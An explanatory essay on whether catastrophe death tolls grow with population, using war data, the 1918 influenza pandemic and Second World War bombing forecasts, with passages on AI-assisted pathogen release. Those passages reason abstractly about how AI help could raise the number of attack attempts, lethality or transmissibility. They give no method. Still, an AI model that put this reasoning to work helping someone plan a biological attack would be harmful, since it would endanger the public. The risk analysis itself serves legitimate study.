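# Whether a catastrophe's death toll scales with the population it strikes, and which pattern AI-caused harm would follow

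## What it means for a death toll to scale with population

Catastrophes differ in what limits their death tolls. Each person sick in an epidemic can infect others, so the disease can keep spreading for as long as it reaches people who have not had it. A bombing raid ends when the aircraft have dropped their bombs, however many people live in the city below. This difference matters when using past disasters to estimate future ones, because the world's population has grown roughly fortyfold since Roman times, and multiplying an old death toll by that growth makes sense only for some events.

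The harms that people fear from artificial intelligence (AI) differ in the same way. A virus engineered with AI help, or a self-copying program, would spread from victim to victim. A fraud campaign in which an AI model talks to each target separately would need more computing power for every additional target.

### Rescaling old death tolls

Two papers by the probability researchers Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb show how the problem comes up in practice. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, gathered 565 wars and mass killings from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 dead. To put ancient and modern events on one scale they multiplied each toll by the growth in world population since:

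Y = X × P(2015) / P(t)

Here X is the recorded toll, P(t) the world population at the time of the event, and P(2015) the 2015 population of 7.2 billion. This calculation is called rescaling. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) rescaled the tolls of 72 epidemics since 429 BC to the 2020 population. Their example is the Antonine plague of 165 to 180, which killed an estimated 7.5 million of the 202 million people then alive, or 3.7%. Its rescaled toll is about 283 million. Both papers also take the world population as the upper bound on deaths from a single event.

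Rescaling can change which of two events ranks as deadlier. The war data give a middle estimate of 13 million dead for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, when the world's population was about 240 million, and 73 million for the Second World War, when it was 2.3 billion. Rescaled, these become roughly 390 million and 228 million. (Cirillo and Taleb think the 13 million figure could be ten times too high.) Rescaling also shortens the average gap between wars with more than 5 million dead, from 93 years to 35.

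The choice between raw and per-capita deaths also affects the dispute over whether war has declined since 1945. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) reports a likely decline from 1947 onwards, but only after dividing war deaths by world population. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) defines a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, regardless of population. By that definition, large wars occurred about every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939 and every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. The dispute is over whether chance alone could explain the longer gaps.

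This is partly a disagreement about values. Cirillo and Taleb used rescaled data mainly for comparability with earlier work, and they side with Robert Epstein, who objected that a falling share of people killed in war is little comfort if the number of dead keeps rising. Rescaling also raises a separate problem of prediction. Today, 3.7% of humanity is 283 million people, but we can expect such a plague to kill that many only if the toll grows in exact proportion to the population.

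### The scaling exponent

A single number expresses that assumption. Suppose that the toll of an event, meaning the deaths it causes, follows the population N as

toll = a × N^alpha

where a is a constant and alpha is the scaling exponent. Moving the event from a population N1 to a population N2 then multiplies its toll by (N2/N1)^alpha. With alpha at 1 the toll is proportional to population, and this is the value that rescaling takes for granted. With alpha at 0 the toll does not depend on population at all.

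The table scales the death toll of a hypothetical event from a world of 500 million people, where it killed 100,000, to a world of 8 billion, a population 16 times as large. It shows the result for three exponents and does the same for the Antonine plague.

| alpha | Toll of the invented event | Antonine plague, carried to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 million | about 283 million |
| 0.81 | about 945,000 | about 142 million |
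| 0 | 100,000 | 7.5 million |

An exponent of 0.81 is close to proportional scaling when the population doubles, raising the toll by 75% instead of 100%. But it gives a toll two fifths below the proportional figure for a sixteenfold increase in population, and one half below it for the growth since the second century. The scaled toll therefore depends more on the value of alpha for older events.

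Alpha differs from the "fat tail" that Cirillo and Taleb chiefly study. A set of events has a fat tail when a few enormous ones account for most of the deaths. Cirillo and Taleb rightly object to comparing "multiplicative" infectious diseases with car accidents or falls from ladders, whose yearly totals barely change. But wars have fat tails too. The parameter that measures the fatness is about 1.6 for rescaled wars and 1.62 for epidemics, so it would be hard to tell from those numbers which kind of event is contagious. How unequal past death tolls were is therefore a poor guide to how any one of them would have grown in a larger population.

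No war or disease can kill more people than exist, but that limit does not make every death toll scale with population. A raid by fifty aircraft would kill so far below the limit that raising it from 2 billion to 8 billion would not change the death toll.

### What runs out first

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote that "a bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many" (Joy, 2000). His essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, is about robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that could copy themselves. Joy added that building nuclear weapons had required, at least for a time, rare raw materials and closely guarded information, whereas the newer dangers would require only knowledge. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) draws a related distinction between catastrophes that are large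 from the start, those that scale up massively in a few steps, and those that cascade through many moderate steps, such as an engineered virus that grows into a pandemic. How each kind of harm scales with population depends on what limits it.

A bombing raid runs out of bombs. Its harm is capacity-limited, which means that a supply the victims do not provide sets the toll. In symbols:

toll = min(k × C, f × N)

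C is the capacity to kill, counted in units such as shells, bombs or crews, and k is the number of deaths per unit. N is the population at risk, meaning everyone the mechanism could in principle reach. The fraction f is the largest share of N that the mechanism could kill, and it is usually below 1 because some people shelter, flee or survive their injuries. The death toll is the smaller of kC and fN, because the attack reaches that limit first.

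Suppose an army has 1,000 shells, each of which kills two people on average, and can kill at most half of any town. In a town of 100,000, the shells would kill 2,000 people, well below the limit of 50,000. In a town of 200,000 they would still kill 2,000, so the exponent alpha is 0. In a hamlet of 1,000, the toll is capped at half the population, so 500 die, and a hamlet twice the size would lose 1,000. There alpha is 1, even though the weapon is the same. The changeover comes at a population of N = k × C / f, which is 4,000 in this case. The exponent therefore depends on how much of the weapon there is compared with the number of people it can reach, not on the type of weapon alone.

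In self-propagating harm, each victim can become a source of further victims, so the capacity to cause harm grows without outside supply once the harm has begun. Epidemiologists describe this with the reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of new infections that one case causes when everyone else is susceptible. With an R0 of 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight. The tenth round of infection after the first case would have 1,024 new cases, and the twentieth would have more than a million.

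The growth slows as the disease meets more and more people who are already immune. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone mixes with everyone and nobody changes their behaviour, the share z of the population that has caught the disease by the end satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

For an R0 of 2 the solution is about 80%, and for 1.5 it is about 58%. Population size, N, does not appear in the equation. If a fixed share d of the infected die, the toll is d × z × N, so doubling N doubles the toll. This is the case in which rescaling works. Cirillo and Taleb warn against basing precautions on models of this kind, since small errors in the inputs compound into large errors in the forecast. That warning is fair for forecasts, but this section uses the equation only to show how the toll depends on N.

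However, contagion does not guarantee an exponent of 1. When R0 is below 1, each chain of infection dies out. At an R0 of 0.5, an arriving case leads to two cases on average, including itself, whether it arrives in a village or a megacity. People also often stop an outbreak long before it runs short of people to infect. If health workers halt a disease with an R0 of 2 after the tenth round, it will have infected about 2,000 people whether the country has one million inhabitants or a hundred million. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa from 2013 to 2016 killed about 11,000 people in a world of more than 7 billion, so population size did not limit its toll.

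### Total population, density and connectivity

"A larger population" can refer to total population, density (the number of people in a given area) or connectivity (the pattern of contacts, journeys or network links along which a harm can spread). Each affects the death toll in a different way.

The plague that struck Athens from 429 to 426 BC shows the problem with scaling a death toll by world population alone. Cirillo and Taleb list about 88,000 deaths in a world of 50 million people, which becomes 13.4 million deaths after rescaling. But the recorded deaths occurred in one city at war. The 50 million included people in China and the Americas, whom the disease could not reach, so adding another 50 million people there would not have changed the number of deaths in Athens.

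The error can also run the other way, because an ancient toll might understate what a similar event would do now. The population at risk has grown faster than the total population. In their paper on wars, Cirillo and Taleb remark that a conflict in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, while a war in the Middle East today could in principle draw in the whole world. For this reason, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) treat the mechanism of global spread separately in *Classifying global catastrophic risks*. A germ that once moved at walking pace can now travel through airports, and a computer worm (a program that copies itself between machines) can travel at the speed of the network. They also point out that dust and toxins can circle the planet without replicating. A catastrophe can therefore harm people on every continent without spreading from victim to victim.

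Density changes the constants in the formulas. If a city doubles its population by spreading outward, a shell that lands in an average street kills as many people as before. If it doubles by packing twice as many people into the same streets, k roughly doubles, and so does the toll from the same number of shells. For an infection that spreads through close contact, crowding can raise R0. Suppose that doubling a city's population also raised R0 from 2 to 4. The share infected would rise from about 80% to about 98%, and the number of infected people would grow by a factor of nearly 2.5. That corresponds to an alpha of about 1.3, which is faster than proportional growth.

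These distinctions limit what we can conclude from a measured exponent. When epidemiologists compare cities' influenza deaths in a single year, they compare places that faced much the same virus with much the same medicine. The larger cities also tend to be denser and better connected, so the exponent reflects those differences as well as population size. Between 1918 and today, almost everything else has changed along with population, including the crowding of homes, the speed of travel and the care of the sick. The assumption that an exponent measured across cities in one year also holds across centuries therefore needs its own evidence.

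### Where the attackers come from

Wars are harder to classify because capacity, C in the formula above, also depends on population. A larger population contains more potential victims, but also more soldiers, more arms workers and more taxpayers to fund both. If C grows as N^b, a toll limited by capacity does too. A researcher who plots war deaths against population could find an exponent near 1 and conclude that war behaves like a contagion, when the deaths rose only because larger countries raise larger armies.

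The anthropologists Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, measured the steps of this chain. They collected figures for societies ranging from small foraging and farming groups to modern states, and fitted power laws relating population, the size of the "war group" (everyone who fought or supported the fighting) and the number of deaths. Their main results follow.

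| Relation | Sample | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population to war group | All 295 societies | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.93 |
| Population to war group | 18 small-scale societies | 0.96 | 0.74 to 1.18 |
| Population to war group | 277 states | 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.01 |
| War group to deaths | 430 conflicts | 1.18 | 1.12 to 1.25 |
| Population to deaths | 65 national records from the two world wars | 0.82 | 0.61 to 1.03 |
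| Population to deaths | 47 smaller US and British conflicts | −0.31 | −1.32 to 0.71 |

Over the whole sample, war groups grow more slowly than the populations behind them. Deaths follow the size of the war group, so Oka and colleagues conclude that population affects deaths only indirectly. The last row is the best evidence for that reading. In the smaller wars of the United States and Britain, national population has no detectable relation to the number of deaths, because deaths depended on the force each country sent. In the world wars, which drew in whole societies, deaths are again related to population. Even there, the interval for 0.82 runs from 0.61 to just above 1, so the data cannot rule out proportionality.

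The first three rows show that pooling different groups can change an exponent. The exponent is 0.96 within small-scale societies and also within states, but 0.86 when the two groups are pooled. This is probably because small-scale societies commit a larger share of their people at any given size, so a single line fitted to both groups is flatter than the line for either. Timing may add to the effect, because observers recorded the small-scale societies during active conflict, while many of the states in the sample were at peace. The 0.86 figure therefore depends partly on the mix of societies in the data, which is a reason not to treat it as a law of human warfare.

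The exponent of 1.18 means that larger war groups are associated with more deaths per member. Oka and colleagues suspect that the extra deaths are mostly of civilians who die after food supply and public health collapse. They cite the Biafra war, which had about 150,000 combatants and killed around a million people, at most 75,000 of them fighters. So k, the deaths per unit of capacity, can rise with the scale of the war.

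None of these figures isolates the effect that matters for rescaling, which is how the toll changes when only the number of people under attack changes. In the world-war data, a country's population supplies both its army and its dead. Isolating the effect would require doubling the people under attack while keeping the attackers, their weapons and their supplies the same. That seldom happens at the scale of nations, so single weapons and single campaigns, where someone counted the bombs or shells, are more informative than totals for whole wars.

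Cotton-Barratt and colleagues separate risks that a small group could trigger from those that need mass participation, and put the rough boundary somewhere between one hundred thousand and one million people. If a small group is enough to carry out an attack, a larger population may well contain more such groups, which would make attacks more frequent but would not by itself make any one attack deadlier.

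AI systems could make the capacity to attack independent of population. Past attackers needed people to fight, build and plan, and the supply of people grew with the population. An AI system that does part of this work relies on compute, the processing power available to train and run such systems. Compute depends on chips, electricity and money, which have grown much faster than population. A country with few inhabitants and large data centres could have more of this capacity than a populous one without them. The exponents that Oka and colleagues found for armies would then not apply. If capacity limited the toll of such an attack, doubling the number of people at risk would not change the toll, but doubling the compute would double it, until f × N became the limit.

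## The 1918 influenza pandemic and what AI help with a pathogen would change

In the simplest model of an epidemic, the death toll grows in proportion to the population. We can test this against the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920, which infected about a third of humanity and killed between 20 million and 100 million people. Officials in several countries recorded deaths by city or district, so researchers can compare large places with small ones and measure alpha. The result is also relevant to a pathogen that someone released deliberately with AI help, since it would spread between people in the same way.

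### Why the share infected stays the same

The previous section gave an equation for z, the share of a population that has caught a disease by the time it dies out:

z = 1 − e^(−R0 × z)

We can derive the equation by counting contacts. If a disease infects a share z of a town of N people, and each infected person has on average R0 contacts close enough to pass it on, the town has R0 × z × N such contacts, or an average of R0 × z per inhabitant. If the contacts fall at random, the number each person has follows a Poisson distribution, and the share of people with none is e^(−R0 × z). Those people escape infection, and they make up 1 − z of the town, so 1 − z = e^(−R0 × z).

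The population size, N, cancels out. A town with twice as many people has twice as many infected people making contacts, but those contacts are spread over twice as many people, so each person's risk stays the same.

The share of people infected is about 58% for an R0 of 1.5, 80% for an R0 of 2 and 94% for an R0 of 3. An epidemic lasts only slightly longer in a larger city than in a smaller one. With an R0 of 2, cases roughly double with each early round of infection, so doubling the population adds about one round before a shortage of uninfected people starts to slow the spread.

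Real epidemics infect fewer people than this. Chowell, Bettencourt and colleagues (2008), in *The 1918–1919 influenza pandemic in England and Wales*, estimated an average reproduction number between 1.3 and 1.9. The equation predicts that 42% of people would be infected at the low end and 77% at the high end, but the worldwide share was about a third. Some people already had immunity from a milder wave in the spring of 1918, some avoided crowds, and people don't mix at random across a country. But these departures from the model change alpha only if they are stronger or weaker in large places than in small ones.

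### Whether contacts rise with population

The derivation assumes R0 is the same in every town. In *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* (2011), Ferrari, Perkins and colleagues examine that assumption by comparing two standard models of transmission. In both, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I is the number who are infectious, and β is a constant for how readily the disease spreads.

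In frequency-dependent transmission, each person has a fixed number of contacts no matter how many people live nearby. New infections appear at the rate β × S × I / N, so R0 does not change with population, and alpha is 1.

In density-dependent transmission, contacts per person grow in proportion to the number of people in a given area, and new infections occur at a rate of β × S × I. Doubling a town's population without enlarging its area therefore doubles R0. If R0 rises from 1.5 to 3, the share infected rises from 58% to 94% and the number infected grows by a factor of 3.2, for an alpha of about 1.7. A second doubling, from 3 to 6, raises the share only to just under 100%, for an alpha of about 1.1. Alpha can therefore stay well above 1 only while a large part of the population escapes infection.

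The evidence that Ferrari and colleagues collected mostly contradicts the usual textbook view that diseases passed directly from person to person have density-dependent transmission. In that view, frequency-dependent transmission applies to sexual infections and diseases carried by insects, on the grounds that people don't have more partners, and insects don't bite more often, in a bigger town. But measles, whooping cough, diphtheria and scarlet fever all pass directly between people, and each has about the same R0 in populations of different sizes. If R0 for hepatitis B were higher in larger populations, people there would tend to catch the virus younger, but surveys of places ranging from a village of a few hundred people to a population of more than 10 million show no such pattern. The evidence on animal diseases is more mixed. A bacterial infection of brushtail possums fits the density-dependent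 model, and several other animal diseases fit neither model.

Ferrari and colleagues explain the human pattern with simulated networks of 100 to 10,000 individuals, in which infection passes only between directly linked individuals. The average number of links per individual stayed at six in one set of networks, grew with the square root of the population in another, and grew in full proportion to the population in a third. Only the third set behaved like the density-dependent model as the networks grew. Contacts rarely increase that much in real populations, probably because people have limited time and space for them. For example, measles spreads largely among schoolchildren, and classrooms in a bigger city are more numerous but not much larger.

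### American cities in 1918

*Influenza and Pneumonia Mortality in 66 Large Cities in the United States* (Acuna-Soto, Viboud and Chowell, 2011) gives the most direct measurement of alpha for the 1918 pandemic. For each year from 1910 to 1920, it fits the previous section's power law to deaths from influenza and from pneumonia in cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. These cities had a combined population of 26.9 million in 1920.

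For influenza deaths in 1918, the estimated exponent alpha was 0.81, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.91. The exponent was statistically indistinguishable from 1 for influenza in all other years and for pneumonia in every year. An exponent of 0.81 implies an influenza death rate about 12% lower in a city twice as large. Chicago, the largest city in the sample, had 27 times as many people as Yonkers, the smallest, so the fitted line puts Chicago's death rate at a little over half of Yonkers's.

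This is the opposite of what density-dependent transmission predicts. If crowding had raised R0 in the large cities, the exponent would have been above 1, but the interval for influenza deaths excludes such values. Acuna-Soto and colleagues suggest that smaller cities may have had worse health care, more poverty or an already less healthy population, but they had no data to test these explanations.

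Part of the gap may also come from how doctors labelled deaths. Autopsies show that most people who died in the pandemic had bacterial pneumonia on top of influenza, so a doctor could reasonably have written either word on the death certificate. In 1918 the 66 cities recorded about 64,000 more influenza deaths and about 48,000 more pneumonia deaths than normal. If doctors in smaller cities were quicker to write "influenza", the influenza exponent would fall below 1 even if the same share of people died everywhere. Acuna-Soto and colleagues doubt that the two labels had a settled meaning, and they think any bias in recording probably ran in this direction. Weighting the two exponents by the number of deaths gives roughly 0.9 for both causes together, which is closer to proportional scaling.

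A city's pneumonia death rate before the pandemic predicted its rate during the pandemic better than its size did. Before the pandemic, Pittsburgh lost 266 people per 100,000 to pneumonia each year and Akron lost 64, although both were large industrial cities. Cities in the sample with high pneumonia death rates from 1910 to 1917 also tended to have high ones from 1918 to 1920, with a rank correlation between 0.64 and 0.72 in each year. Acuna-Soto and colleagues attribute this to lasting features of each city's buildings and social conditions.

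### India, England and Wales

The pandemic killed more people in India than in any other country, probably more than 15 million. In *A geographic analysis of population density thresholds in the influenza pandemic*, Chandra, Kassens-Noor and colleagues (2013) examined whether population density affected the losses there. Because they did not trust the official death counts, they used six censuses of 199 districts to estimate how many people each district would have had without the pandemic, and treated the shortfall as the population loss. They then used a statistical procedure to search for the density that best divided the districts into two groups. Calcutta, with 35,000 people per square mile, distorted the search, so they left it out of the main analysis.

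The best dividing line was 175 people per square mile. Districts below it lost 3.72% of their population and districts above it lost 4.69%, a rate about a quarter higher. A line at 435 people per square mile fitted almost as well and gave a wider gap, with losses of 3.51% below it and 5.85% above. Higher death rates in denser districts are what we would expect if crowding helped the virus spread.

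The records from England and Wales show both patterns. Acuna-Soto and colleagues, summarising work by Chowell and colleagues, report that death rates were 30 to 40% higher in cities and towns than in rural areas. Among rural areas, though, the less populous ones had higher death rates, and among cities population made no difference. Neither population density nor crowding in homes predicted deaths across England and Wales as a whole. Niall Johnson and his co-authors mapped death rates in 306 administrative units and also found lower rates in sparsely populated areas. They found a clear divide between north and south as well, with the north hit harder.

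The results differ partly because the studies compare different places. The gap in England and Wales is mainly between town and country, which the American sample cannot show because it contains only large cities. A single exponent fitted to cities, towns and villages together would mix this gap with any trend within each group, just as the pooled exponent for war groups mixed small-scale societies with states. The Indian study measures density instead of population, and a populous district can have a low density if it covers a large area.

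Estimates of the death toll also depend on how researchers count the dead. Estimates from death records had put Japan's toll at 0.47 to 0.88% of the population. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) used the census method and found a population loss of 3.62 to 3.71%, at least four times as high. That loss can include people who moved away and babies who were never conceived, so it is not only deaths. But death records miss some deaths, and if rural registrars missed more of them, a study based on those records would make the countryside look safer than it was.

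Deaths also varied between places for reasons that have little to do with population. *Understanding mortality in the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic in England and Wales* (Pearce et al., 2011) found that influenza in the first and third waves killed more people in the younger, more northerly and poorer parts of the two countries. Timing may have affected the Indian result. The virus probably entered through the port of Bombay, and *The evolution of pandemic influenza* reports that the epidemic slowed and became less deadly as it crossed the country. Many of India's dense districts lie along the coast, so some of their extra deaths may reflect how early the virus arrived. Chandra and colleagues also had no data on poverty.

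The studies disagree about whether larger or denser places had somewhat higher or lower death rates, but these differences are small compared with the difference in the number of people exposed, and no study found an alpha close to 0. If each American city's toll had been independent of its population, Chicago's death rate would have been one twenty-seventh of Yonkers's, but the fitted line puts it at about half.

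### Speed and final toll

City size had a clearer effect on when influenza arrived. In *Spatial dynamics of the 1918 influenza pandemic*, Eggo, Cauchemez and Ferguson (2010) used weekly deaths from 246 towns and cities in England and Wales to work out when each became infected during the autumn wave. They then fitted a "gravity model", in which the risk of infection spreading from one town to another depends on their populations and the distance between them. A town's weekly risk of infection rose with its population to the power 0.40, so a town twice as large faced a risk about a third higher.

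But the autumn wave reached all 246 places in only about ten weeks, so a town's small size only delayed its arrival. Remoteness did not protect small towns much either, since in the best-fitting model, isolated towns had nearly as much total exposure as towns with many neighbours. Eggo and colleagues could not confirm the effect of population in the United States, where they had data from only 47 widely spaced cities.

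Modern data suggest that people in larger cities have more contacts, which could explain faster spread there. Schläpfer, Bettencourt and colleagues examined 15 months of mobile-phone records from 1.6 million users in Portugal in *The scaling of human interactions with city size* (2012). They counted two people as contacts if each had called the other. The total number of contacts in a city grew as N^1.12, where N is its population, so contacts per person grew as N^0.12. (They describe this as 12% more contacts for each doubling of population, but the exponent implies about 9%.) A resident of Lisbon had nearly twice as many contacts as a resident of Lixa, a town of about 4,000.

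To see how this affects an epidemic, Schläpfer and colleagues simulated an infection spreading through the phone network and measured how quickly it reached 100 people. The speed grew as city population raised to a power between 0.11 and 0.15. Nobody recovers in their model, so it can't show how many people would escape infection.

The final-size equation can fill that gap if we know how R0 changes with city size. In *The Scaling of Human Contacts in Reaction-Diffusion Processes on Heterogeneous Metapopulation Networks*, Tizzoni, Sun and colleagues (2014) found that contacts among Twitter users grow similarly, with the total rising as N^1.11 to N^1.20 depending on how they drew the boundaries. In their epidemic model, R0 rises in proportion to contacts per person. The table applies that rule to two cities, one ten times as large as the other. With the Portuguese exponent of 0.12, R0 is 1.32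 times as high in the larger city.

| R0, smaller city | R0, larger city | Share infected, smaller city | Share infected, larger city | Growth in number infected | Implied alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.98 | 58% | 79% | 13.6 times | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 80% | 91% | 11.4 times | 1.06 |
| 3 | 3.95 | 94% | 98% | 10.4 times | 1.02 |

For a disease that spreads easily, the extra contacts barely change the share of the population that is eventually infected. They matter most when R0 is close to 1. A disease with an R0 of 0.9 in the smaller city would die out there after a few cases. In the larger city, its R0 would be about 1.19, and it could infect nearly 30% of the population. Tizzoni and colleagues find a similar effect between cities, where a disease needs less travel to spread across the whole network if contacts rise with city size.

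The reproduction numbers for 1918 were low enough that we should see some of this effect. From the table, we would expect an alpha of around 1.1, but the American cities gave 0.81 for influenza. Phone calls and Twitter mentions may be poor measures of the contacts that spread influenza, since a person can gather hundreds of acquaintances over 15 months and still share a room with only a few people each day. Large cities in 1918 may also have had more contacts but offset them with better care or firmer public measures. Eggo and colleagues think strict measures in some American cities help explain why the severity of the autumn wave varied so much between cities.

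Early data from the COVID-19 pandemic show more transmission in larger places. Cardoso and Gonçalves (2020), in *Urban Scaling of COVID-19 Epidemics*, compared counties in the United States with cities in Brazil and Germany, using cases and deaths through mid-May 2020. The contact rate they inferred rose with population, but by much less than density-dependent transmission would require. Population explained the differences better than density did. The exponent for contacts was about a third across counties and about 0.2 across whole metropolitan areas, and the effect was weaker still across states. These figures come from confirmed cases in the first months, when testing was uneven and the virus had not yet spread widely in many smaller places, so they are better evidence of how fast the epidemic spread than of its final toll.

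How fast a disease spreads can also change the toll when people respond during the epidemic. If a vaccine arrives after a year, a disease that has infected half the population by then will kill far more people than one that has infected a tenth, even if both would eventually have infected 80% without the vaccine. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) counts about 3.5 million COVID-19 deaths in the first 72 weeks and cites modelling in which up to eight times as many people would have died in some countries without restrictions. In those countries, the response limited the toll long before the virus ran out of people to infect, so the final-size equation would have greatly overestimated it.

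### Projecting 1918 onto a modern population

Medicine is roughly the same across cities in a single year, but it has changed since 1918. Marani and colleagues measure past epidemics by deaths per year as a share of world population, which assumes an alpha of 1, as in the rescaling of the Antonine plague. They fitted their distribution of severity to epidemics between 1600 and 1945, leaving out those that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. Assuming an alpha of 1 is fairly safe for epidemics that nobody could treat. To estimate what the 1918 virus would do now, we also need to know how d, the share of infected people who die, has changed.

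Murray, Lopez and colleagues tried to allow for this in *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (2006), using death records for 1915 to 1923 from places that had kept good ones. The sample covered 27 countries, 24 American states and 9 Indian provinces, according to a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota (*Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million*, 2006). The excess death rate ranged from 0.25% in Wisconsin to 7.8% in India's Central Provinces and Berar. Income per person explained about half of the variation. A 10% higher income went with a 9 to 10% lower death rate, so double the income went with roughly half the death rate.

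Murray and colleagues applied this relation to incomes and populations in 2004. They estimated that a similar virus would kill 62 million people, with a range of 51 million to 81 million, 96% of them in the developing world. Scaling the 1918 toll by population alone gives a much larger number. A common estimate is that the pandemic killed 50 million to 100 million people when the world had less than a third of its 2004 population, so the same death rate in 2004 would mean at least 150 million to 300 million deaths.

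The contrast is sharper for the United States, where Murray and colleagues projected 297,000 deaths. The US Department of Health and Human Services had estimated 1.9 million, which is close to what we get by tripling the original pandemic's 670,000 American deaths to match the country's population growth. That estimate is more than six times the projection by Murray and colleagues, mostly because they expected a richer country to lose a smaller share of its people.

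The projection assumes that the relationship between income and death rates across places in 1918 also holds between 1918 and 2004. Murray and colleagues think income stands in for nutrition, other illnesses, living conditions and nursing care. The projection accounts for medicine only through income, so it gives a country in 2004 the same death rate as an equally rich country in 1918, even though doctors in 2004 had antibiotics. Bacterial pneumonia played a part in most of the 1918 deaths, so leaving out antibiotics could make the projection too high for poorer countries.

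There are also reasons to think the estimate is too low. In a commentary published with the paper, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson wrote that it implies death rates in rich countries a third of those in 1918, which he considered rather optimistic. He added that nobody knew how pandemic influenza would affect the 35 million people then living with HIV. Michael Osterholm, the director of CIDRAP, told its reporter that rich countries rely on just-in-time deliveries, have hardly any spare hospital beds and import most of their medicines. A pandemic that stopped shipping could leave them with little of the care their income normally buys.

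The link between income and deaths is also less certain for later pandemics. The review *The association between socioeconomic status and pandemic influenza* lists an analysis of the 2009 pandemic in 20 countries that found no significant relation between national income and mortality. That pandemic was far milder than the one in 1918, so the finding may be weak evidence about a severe one. Still, it is a reason not to treat the 62 million as a firm correction to the rescaled figure. Population growth raises the number of people a virus like the 1918 one could infect by a known factor, but the death rate per infection could plausibly have changed a lot or a little.

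### How AI help would change the risk

A pathogen released on purpose would follow the same arithmetic once it was spreading, and we can write the expected number of deaths per year as

expected deaths = attempts per year × chance that an attempt starts an epidemic × d × z × N

The last three terms give the toll of one epidemic, which depends on the pathogen, the population and how well people respond. The epidemic can reach a second city or continent without the attacker supplying more of the pathogen. If an agent does not pass between people, its toll depends on how much of it the attacker can make and spread, so the toll is capacity-limited, like that of a bombing raid.

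AI help could increase the number of attempts, or their chance of success, by giving more people the skills to carry one out. If it doubled the number of competent attempts with a given pathogen, expected deaths per year would double, but no single epidemic would be any worse. A larger population probably contains more would-be attackers as well as more potential victims. If both grow in proportion to the population, expected deaths per year grow with its square, even though alpha for each epidemic is still 1.

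AI could also help someone make the agent more dangerous. A higher d would raise the toll in direct proportion. A higher R0 would matter most near the threshold at 1. With an R0 of 0.9, a single case leads to about ten cases on average, including itself, before the chain ends. With an R0 of 1.1, an epidemic that takes hold in the simple model infects about 18% of the population, or 1.4 billion people in a world of 8 billion. Raising R0 from 2 to 2.2 would make far less difference, since most people would catch the disease anyway.

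OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, separated these two kinds of help. A model reached the "High" threshold for biological risk if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and the "Critical" threshold if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Crossing the lower threshold would mainly increase the number of people who could make an attempt, while crossing the higher one could raise the death toll of a single epidemic.

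The best direct evidence on novices is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks of the kind needed to work with viruses. One group could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core series, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

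This suggests that the models of that time did not turn many novices into competent laboratory workers. But only a handful of people in either group finished, so the trial could have missed a fairly large effect on completion. It also tested only novices, whereas someone designing a more dangerous agent would probably be a trained biologist. That person would already have the practical skills most of the novices lacked, and might need a different kind of help.

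## The bombing of cities, 1940 to 1945

In 1937 a British government committee estimated that a German air attack lasting sixty days would kill 600,000 people. German bombs, flying bombs and rockets actually killed about 60,000 British civilians in more than five years. The committee had multiplied the expected weight of bombs by a fixed number of casualties per ton, but casualties per ton varied a great deal. They depended much more on how closely people lived, whether they had shelter and whether fires spread than on the city's total population.

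### The forecast

Richard Titmuss's *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), an official history of Britain's wartime social services, traces the multiplier to the First World War. Sixteen German night raids on London in 1917 and 1918 had killed 270 people and injured 818. The Air Staff, who planned for the Royal Air Force, divided these 1,088 casualties by an estimated 21 tons of bombs and got 52 casualties per ton, which they rounded to 50. They expected a third of casualties to die.

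The Air Staff's forecasts of bomb tonnage kept rising. In 1924 they expected up to 100 tons to fall on London on the first day and less after that. By 1937 they thought Germany would soon have 1,710 bombers, able to drop 2,250 tons a day. They assumed that a third of the bombers would attack France, and further deductions for weather, defences and losses left 644 tons a day.

The committee's forecast of 600,000 killed and 1.2 million injured follows from these figures. At 50 casualties per ton, 1.8 million casualties would take 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day for sixty days, which is close to the Air Staff's estimate.

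Later forecasts were even worse. According to reports from the Spanish Civil War, 42 tons of bombs caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in March 1938, so the Home Office raised the multiplier to 72 casualties per ton, including 24 deaths. The history blog Airminded combines that rate with the heaviest tonnage forecast, 3,500 tons on the first day and 700 tons a day after that. Over sixty days this comes to 44,800 tons and nearly 1.1 million deaths. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

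The table compares the 1937 forecast with the figures Titmuss gives for the whole war.

| | Forecast for sixty days | United Kingdom, whole war |
|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs | about 36,000 | about 71,000 |
| Killed | 600,000 | about 60,000 |
| Injured | 1,200,000 | about 235,000 |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | about 4 |

The planners overestimated how fast the bombs would fall, but their larger error was in the casualties per ton. They expected nearly 10,000 tons on London in the first fortnight, which is more than German aircraft dropped on the city in the entire war. But the total tonnage on Britain was about twice what the sixty-day forecast implied, and it killed a tenth as many people as forecast.

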